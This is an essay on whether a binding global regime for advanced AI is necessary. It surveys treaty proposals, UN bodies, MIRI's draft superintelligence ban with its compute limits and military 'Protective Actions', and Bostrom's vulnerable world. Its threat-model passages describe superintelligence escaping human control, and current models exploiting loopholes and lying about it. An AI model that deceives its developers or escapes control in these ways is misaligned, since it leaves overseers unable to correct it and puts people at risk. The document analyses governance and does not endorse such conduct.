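# Is a binding, enforceable global regime for advanced AI necessary?

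## What it means to call a global AI regime necessary

A global regime for advanced AI would be a set of rules, institutions and procedures by which states jointly govern the most capable AI systems. States already run such regimes for nuclear material, chemical weapons and civil aviation, but they have no binding one for advanced AI. Some people who study the matter hold that no country can make advanced AI safe for its own citizens until every relevant state accepts enforceable rules. Others think that national law, voluntary cooperation or the strength of a leading state could provide the same safety, and some consider a global regime itself dangerous.

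"Advanced AI" covers both frontier AI and superintelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, a standard that doesn't change as the technology improves. A rule about frontier models therefore always applies to someone, but a rule about superintelligence may have no effect until a developer is about to build it.

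The idea of binding international control entered the mainstream debate in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 22 May, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would cover every project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies might adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries might then write it into law. The three wanted no licences or audits for projects below the threshold. Eight days later, the Future of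 Life Institute's *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) also used existing agreements as models, in this case the nuclear and biological weapons treaties.

The Elders, a group of former presidents, ministers and senior UN officials, asked for more in May 2023. They wanted a country or group of countries to request, through the UN General Assembly, that the International Law Commission (the UN's body of treaty drafters) write a treaty creating an AI safety agency. They set no threshold and asked for action "as a matter of priority". *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) contrasts OpenAI, which raised the possibility of binding rules once systems reach a certain level, with The Elders and Pope Francis, who wanted them immediately. Baker also points out that these early calls were very abstract and contained little about how a regime would work or which activities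 it would control. More detailed proposals followed, and by early 2025 there were enough for *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) to compare their thresholds.

### Binding, enforceable and global

Advocates of a regime usually want rules that are binding, enforceable and global. Rules are binding when they create a legal obligation under international law, as a treaty does. Declarations, standards and pledges, which lawyers call soft law, guide conduct without creating such an obligation. Rules are enforceable when somebody can detect a violation and penalize the violator. They are global when they reach every relevant state, which for frontier AI means at least every state where someone could build it. Existing arrangements show that these three properties vary independently.

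The Paris Agreement on climate change is binding on more than 190 parties but has very little enforcement. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, in the Harvard International Review, explains that a party's main legal duty is to submit a national target for cutting emissions and to make later targets stronger. No party has a legal duty to meet its target, and one that falls short risks little beyond its reputation.

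American export controls on advanced chips are enforceable but not global. They are domestic laws with penalties, and Baker describes their purpose as restricting China's ability to acquire the chips that advanced AI requires. They create no obligation under international law, and China never agreed to them. A group of states can also impose such controls together, as Western governments did during the Cold War when they coordinated an arms embargo on the Eastern Bloc through a committee known as COCOM.

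The United Nations offers an example of broad participation without obligation. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, set up a scientific panel and a yearly discussion open to all member states. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and no government has to act on them.

The requirements that a regime be binding, enforceable and global can conflict. The Harvard International Review suggests that the Kyoto Protocol's binding, jointly negotiated targets probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States, and that the Paris Agreement won wider membership by letting each state set its own targets. Baker sees a similar tension for AI. Frontier development is concentrated in a few countries, so a small group could agree sooner than the whole world. But the harms would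 probably cross borders, and states with no say in the rules would have less reason to accept them.

### What exists in December 2026

No binding global regime covers frontier AI. The closest thing to a binding instrument is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it, but China has not.

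A state that signs a treaty is not bound to carry it out until it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention in June 2026, but in October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count towards those three because it is not a member state. The convention enters into force a little over three months after the fifth ratification. If the four remaining ratifications came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

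The convention covers the effect of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law at every stage of a system's life. Parties must apply it in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. The duty is looser for all other private actors. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from their activities, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private actors and the EU will do so through its own AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for other measures.

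The exclusions matter more for frontier AI. The convention excludes national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. Private companies build most frontier models, and a company training one could therefore fall largely outside the convention. Yet much of the worry about loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them, concerns what happens during development. The convention also sets no limit on capability or computing power.

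Enforcement is mild. Each party designates its own oversight body, reports to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that, and settles disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. There are no international inspections and no penalties, and a party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

The looseness of the Council of Europe's AI convention was partly deliberate. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the "framework" form to a 2020 feasibility study, which argued that detailed obligations might be premature, that states would join a looser treaty more readily, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova reads the successive drafts as showing that negotiators lowered the level of protection as they went, notably by regulating private actors only indirectly, although the Parliamentary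 Assembly of the Council of Europe had always wanted the treaty to cover them. Stoyanova does not conclude that the obligations are weak, because courts can give abstract duties content by reading them alongside human rights law. That is a fair defence of the convention as a human rights treaty, but it does little to help anyone determine whether a particular training run is safe.

The UN's two bodies have far wider membership but no power to impose rules. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, without a vote, and confined them to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. Its job is to assess existing research in an annual summary report and shorter briefs on particular themes.

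Even this modest mandate met resistance. The Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States strongly opposed, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The complaint was that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a notice from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes one of its central worries, that by the time evidence about AI is clear it may be too late to act on it. In September, the panel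 warned about loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year so that governments and other interested parties can discuss the panel's report and share experience. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the digital governance project CADE, lists the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary as gaps between rich and poor countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The list does not include limits on frontier development. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which could in principle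 prepare the ground for firmer rules, though the resolution does not provide for any. The Assembly may decide, at its session beginning in 2027, whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

### Necessary for what, from when, and compared with what

To call a global AI regime necessary is to say that some aim can't be achieved without it. In full, the claim is that once AI reaches capability level C, a binding, enforceable global regime can achieve aim A and no available alternative in the set S can. Two people who both call a regime necessary can still disagree widely, because they may have different capability levels, aims or alternatives in mind.

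Whether a global AI regime is necessary depends on its aim. OpenAI wanted its proposed agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions to individual countries. The Elders also wanted AI's benefits to reach poorer countries, and a regime might be necessary for that for different reasons. The aim also usually depends on an unstated level of acceptable risk. If the aim is to remove all risk of catastrophe, almost any precaution is necessary and probably no set of them is enough. Aiming instead for a tolerable level of risk requires specifying that level, which few people do.

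The capability level C is just as unsettled. Most treaty proposals use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, because computation is easier to measure than danger. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulation at thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations), a ten-thousandfold range. Setting C lower makes the claim stronger, because the regime must then be necessary for weaker systems too.

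Disputes over the alternatives are the hardest to settle. Scholefield and colleagues report three reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to domestic rules. AI hardware has a global supply chain, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation across borders; harms will not stay inside one jurisdiction; and competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. These are good reasons to think that purely domestic rules fall short, but they do not show that the agreement has to be binding or that voluntary cooperation would fail. The supply-chain point seems to be more about how to run an agreement than whether to have one. An advocate of necessity has to rule out every alternative in S, while a critic has to show, not just assert, that one of them works.

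A global regime could also be necessary without being sufficient. OpenAI listed the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe as a separate requirement, and called it an open research question. If that is right, an inspectorate could be necessary and still fail, because inspectors would have no safe design to require. A regime could also be binding, enforceable and global but have the wrong content. Baker observes that a treaty that covers only harmful uses of AI would do much to counter deliberate misuse, but would not deal with a system that malfunctions or escapes control in a use the treaty allows.

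The need for a regime does not make it easier for states to agree on one. Baker judged in 2024 that binding rules were unlikely to come immediately because the United States and China were reluctant to accept limits on their sovereignty, and noted that the IAEA's statute had taken more than ten years from the first UN discussions. If that is still true, the claim of necessity could still be correct, but the aim would go unmet unless politics changes.

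A regime may be desirable without being necessary if it lowers the risk with acceptable drawbacks but other means would also suffice. It can also be necessary for a goal without being desirable. According to OpenAI, stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", with no guarantee of success. A reader could accept that such surveillance is necessary for a ban and reject the ban for that reason.

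Five positions dominate the dispute:

- States should ban the development of superintelligence everywhere now, and enforce the ban, because nobody knows how to build it safely.
- Development can continue under ordinary rules up to some level of capability, beyond which only a binding international regime can keep it safe.
- National laws, joined up by shared standards and voluntary cooperation between governments and companies, can manage the risk without a global treaty.
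- A state that keeps a commanding lead, or that can deter its rivals from reckless projects, can provide the security that others seek from a treaty.
- States should not build a global regime at all, because the power it concentrated and the progress it blocked would do more harm than the risks it removed.

Supporters of a ban and supporters of a threshold agree that a regime is necessary and differ mainly over what it should restrict. Those who favor national law and those who favor a national lead dispute which alternatives to a regime should be considered, and each group distrusts the other's alternative nearly as much as it distrusts a treaty. Opponents who expect a regime to do harm can accept that it is the only way to achieve a particular aim and still reject it, so evidence of necessity alone will not persuade them.

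## The view that only an enforced global ban is safe

The best-known advocates of a global ban on superintelligence are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, and Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI. Yudkowsky made the case in TIME in March 2023, responding to an open letter calling for AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He thought the pause would be better than nothing but too little, so he did not sign. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning all AI development above an agreed amount of computation and negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the ban.

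In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Two months later MIRI's technical governance team drafted a full treaty for a ban, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

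### The steps of the argument

The case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control, and humanity would probably not survive that.
2. Any developer that built one, in any country, could bring this about for everyone.
3. The expected rewards are so large that some developer will go ahead unless somebody stops it.
4. Therefore nothing short of a ban in every country, with monitoring and enforcement, is enough.

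The first premise rests on how developers make AI systems. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights until the model performs well, and nobody can read the model's goals off those weights or edit them to install a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers already fail at easier tasks. Users can get models to produce what their developers tried to prevent, and models exploit loopholes in their assignments and lie about it. A far more capable system with goals that left out human survival might kill people to stop them building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. If AI systems took over AI research, they might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years.

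The case for a global ban needs a second premise, which is that a country that forbids superintelligence is still exposed to one built elsewhere. Without it, governments could forbid superintelligence at home, as they do many dangerous products, without asking the rest of the world to do the same. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The second premise holds even if somebody solves the control problem, since a rival could ignore the solution.

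The third premise explains why the ban must also be enforced. If nobody wanted to build superintelligence, a declaration would be enough. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization but has indicated that xAI joined the race because the race would go on anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this incentive rests largely on a mistake. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, they accept that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think these odds are badly wrong, and that leaders who understood the real ones would fear for their own lives, want a treaty and help to enforce it. The major powers would warn any leaders who remained unconvinced that they would treat an attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to everyone's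 survival. If a state pressed on, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, and even war if that state chose to escalate.

They cite North Korea as reassurance, because it has never used its nuclear weapons and seems to understand that nobody would win a nuclear war. The comparison is weaker than it looks because North Korea still built the weapons in defiance of international law, and a ban on superintelligence has to prevent it from being built at all.

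The conclusion also requires that milder measures fail. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because regulators do not know how to make a superintelligence safe either. They doubt that better defences would suffice, since some technologies favour the attacker and a superintelligence might invent more of them. They also object to pausing briefly and letting AI systems work out how to control their successors, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it.

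### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the treaty would presume that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. It states these limits in FLOP of training computation and in multiples of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

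| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but within the limits above | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
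| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities, within 120 days of the treaty's start |

These limits would stop much more than superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times the limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models, but training a new one on that scale would require a special exemption, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The drafters use computation as a stand-in for capability because nobody can confidently predict capability before training, and they set the limit low because setting it too high might be an irreversible mistake.

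The rule on clusters is meant to make the training limits hard to evade. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. At a realistic speed, these chips would perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years for 10<sup>24</sup>. A small hidden cluster could therefore do training that should be monitored, but it would be too slow to be practical for forbidden training. Governments would register every larger cluster, update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and states outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any.

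Limits on computation do not last if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and 16 chips in an office could then train it in a week. A single invention can also bring years of improvement at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

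For this reason, the draft would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

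Scher and colleagues think the research ban could be enforced because so few people do the relevant research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. Governments would interview these researchers, track their employment and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

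The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. A state suspected of cheating would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the council agreed to the inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

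If a party broke the rules, the council could demand more monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party could take such action on credible evidence without the council's prior consent, and the council would review it afterwards. The acting state would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. States outside the treaty would face these measures too, even though they had never accepted its obligations, which goes well beyond the usual sense of a binding agreement.

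The treaty has no end date, and the halt might last for decades. A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence.

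It may be hard to say when that has happened. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none that specifies what would end the whole agreement. Governments might disagree with an expert panel about which risks count and how much caution is enough, and companies would have a strong incentive to meet the wording of a condition without removing the danger. Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, with the parties creating an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for resuming development. The paper also recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, because a holdout might build a frontier data centre that fast and the parties would need time to respond. The longer notice in MIRI's draft protects the remaining parties from a state that leaves to race.

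Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, risk leaks of secrets through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. In November 2025 they judged the plan technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. They assumed the training methods of mid-2025 and models that could not yet contribute much to building a superintelligence just by being run. If models can do that, inspectors would have to check what existing models are used for, which is harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

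### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a more general case for strong global institutions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output that lasts over a decade.

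Three features define the semi-anarchic default condition. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve problems of coordination between states, especially where national security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which technology could make such a world fragile:

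- **Type 1:** Mass destruction becomes easy enough for small groups. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors gain both the means to devastate civilization and strong reasons to use them, for example if whichever nuclear power struck first would survive.
- **Type 2b:** A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
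- **Type 0:** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause the disaster by accident. They would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they misjudged the danger.

Bostrom then considers what could make such a world safe. Halting all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research could be sensible. Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1, where a handful of destructive people may be enough. That leaves preventive policing, which stops individuals before they act, and global governance, which stops states. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger every other. In the most extreme version of preventive policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and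 software scans the recordings for signs of an attack. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom also doubts that the world could wait for a clear danger and then act. Negotiations can take decades, and the time between the first obvious sign and the catastrophe might be very short. The superpowers lived with an undisputed risk of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still managed only limited disarmament.

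Bostrom names artificial intelligence only as one of several technologies that might produce a Type 2a vulnerability, but the argument for a ban fits his scheme quite well. In one of the paper's thought experiments, the Manhattan Project's scientists calculate a 1 percent chance that the first atomic bomb will ignite the atmosphere, and they need ten more years of study to be sure. They might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. AI developers who expect a rival to go ahead are in a similar position, and Bostrom's remedy is global governance. If training later became cheap enough for small groups, the problem would be closer to Type 1 and the remedy closer to policing, which roughly describes MIRI's controls on chips and researchers. But some developers may be wrong about the danger, as in Type 0. A world authority that shared their optimism would approve the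 fatal project, so advocates of a ban have to win the argument about risk as well as build the institution.

The paper supports a weaker conclusion than some readers draw from it. Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, and Bostrom does not conclude that the world should, on balance, build mass surveillance or a powerful global authority. He mentions the danger of lasting oppression and leaves others to weigh it against the benefits. His argument does not require a treaty either, since one dominant superpower able to impose safety on everyone else would also satisfy it. Anyone who uses the paper to argue for a ban on superintelligence still has to establish the first premise, that superintelligence is a black ball.

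### The case as its advocates put it in 2026

The most detailed restatement of this view this year is a short essay in the online magazine Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). It begins with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. The American government responded with voluntary testing before release and with export controls. Miotti thinks both are inadequate because they treat AI as a weapon that humans control, while a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives.

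Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states that do the same. Miotti argues for acting soon because a ban is enforceable only while development needs scarce chips and data centres large enough to see from space. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware could put superintelligence within reach of terrorists. Miotti mentions export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as measures against developers outside the coalition. The essay does not propose military strikes, which makes the proposal easier to accept than MIRI's draft but leaves open what happens if sanctions fail.

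On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to seek one outright. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), published by the news site Zeteo on 15 September, Soares urged readers to heed the warning signs. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published by TIME on 23 September, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". On the advocates' reasoning, an American law could only be a first step, because it would leave every foreign developer free to continue.

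Political support had been growing for about a year. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories Miotti lists range from Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Because the prohibition would be provisional, a person could sign the statement while thinking the danger fairly unlikely.

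### How sure one has to be

Critics mostly attack the first premise. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in the same magazine, Persuasion, is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". It traces the idea that systems like ChatGPT will abruptly turn into a runaway superintelligence to science fiction. But a ban can come before the thing it bans, and Scher and colleagues cite the treaty against blinding laser weapons as an example of acting early. The objection is stronger when it concerns the evidence. Lying and cheating by current models show that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want, but not that a superintelligence would want people dead or that people could not correct it in time.

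Expert opinion gives only limited support to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose near certainty of catastrophe goes far beyond most experts' estimates. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is a remarkable level of concern, but most respondents gave a lower figure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilization at 10 to 25 percent.

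Proponents of a ban reply that near certainty is unnecessary. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend the first premise, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to justify a ban. Regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Governments can also lift a ban that turns out to be needless, whereas extinction is irreversible, and there may be no clear warning before it becomes unavoidable.

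This is a strong argument for doing something drastic, but whether it supports a ban depends on the probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a ban, *f* the chance that the ban fails to prevent superintelligence, and *w* the chance that the ban itself causes something comparably bad, such as a world war over enforcement or a permanent tyranny. The ban then lowers the total risk by roughly *p*(1 − *f*) − *w*. If *f* is 30 percent and *p* is 95 percent, the ban removes about 66 percentage points of risk before subtracting *w*, so *w* would have to be about that high to cancel the benefit. If *p* is 10 percent, a *w* of only 7 percent would cancel it. The figures for *f* and *w* are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that a ban would forgo. It still shows why someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent has to examine the dangers of enforcement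 much more carefully than someone who is nearly certain of disaster.

A lower estimate of the risk also makes the alternatives compare better with a ban. If licensing or a slower pace could halve a 10 percent risk, the remaining 5 percent might be close to what an imperfect ban would leave. Halving a 95 percent risk would still leave almost even odds of extinction. Scher and colleagues would answer that licensing can't halve the risk, because no licensing authority knows what a safe superintelligence looks like. That may be right, but the case for a ban then depends on a confident claim about how hard the control problem is rather than on the size of the stakes.

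The 10 percent version also weakens the case that states would comply. Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to keep a treaty because breaking it would be suicide, but they concede that a government that saw only a 5 percent risk might gamble. A government that accepted the 10 percent figure would be in nearly the same position, with a nine in ten chance of survival and perhaps of decisive power over its rivals. It might well sign a ban, but the other parties could not count on fear alone to make it comply and would have to rely more on inspections and the threat of force.

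## The view that a binding regime becomes necessary at a certain level of capability

People who think banning superintelligence today would sacrifice too much or be too dangerous may still expect the world to need strict international control later. On this view, national laws and ordinary safety practice are enough below a certain level of capability, but above it only binding rules with inspections and penalties can keep development safe. OpenAI's leaders broadly took this position in 2023. People who hold this view usually add that governments must build the means of control well before using them, because negotiations that started at the threshold would finish too late.

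Waiting lets people keep the benefits of AI in the meantime, and time gained by slowing development may also be more useful later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research, but it is weaker when applied to institutions, because governments could have spent the years since 2023 learning to inspect data centres even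 if researchers could learn little from the models inside them.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty based on this position in March 2025. It would bind states at once, but whether they had to stop a particular model would depend on what its examiners found. The treaty would cover public and private developers, and both military and civilian models. To be effective, it would have to include the United States and China.

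The process starts with a compute threshold, for which the proposal gives no figure. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan, would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count compute. Experts disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or also later improvements and the computation it uses when it runs. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

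Crossing the threshold means that a model must be examined, not that it is dangerous. A safety institute or another public body would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could check whether the developer protects the model from theft, manages risk properly and has a strong safety culture. Companies that rent out computing power would report how much each customer uses, so that a developer could not easily escape examination by failing to report that it had crossed the threshold.

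The institutes would then judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse. They could require the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. Regulators in other industries already work this way. The American nuclear regulator, for example, has set a goal for new reactors of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the treaty's member states would have to ensure that the developer paused work on that model. Other developers could continue working on models that had passed.

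Several earlier proposals would have reserved the most powerful models for a single international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would let only a joint laboratory train models using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and would let nobody exceed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues exempt no laboratory, so an international project would face the same tests as a company.

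The proposal's weak point is how the institutes would judge risk. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. For many models, the institutes could probably establish neither, because the science of testing is still immature. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes might have to stop nearly every model above the threshold or almost none, depending on whether uncertainty counted against the developer or in its favour.

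It also matters which country's institute tests a model. The deepest tests expose trade and state secrets, so an institute may only be able to run them on models from its own country, and other governments would then have to accept the results. The United States and China would each be relying on the other's testers to halt the other's best model. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did comparable work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could reduce the suspicion, but they leave enforcement to each state, and their list of provisions includes no penalty for a government that lets a forbidden project continue.

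### What the calls of 2026 ask for

The idea that a bad test result should trigger a halt is older than the treaty proposal. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the mildest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the next, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In another, they share a single auditor and all pause if any developer's model fails. Only the strictest version legally requires developers to run the tests and to stop if they discover dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett warned that agreements between competitors might violate antitrust law.

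Most of the prominent calls of 2026 fall short of the strictest version of this view. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It says society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

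The signatories ask only that Washington back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They do not ask for a treaty, or even a slowdown, which allowed people with different aims to sign. John Schulman of Thinking Machines commented that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. One example of what building the tools could involve is a proposal from IFP, an American think tank, for the US government's AI testing centre and industry to jointly lead a consortium that would prototype and deploy verification technology.

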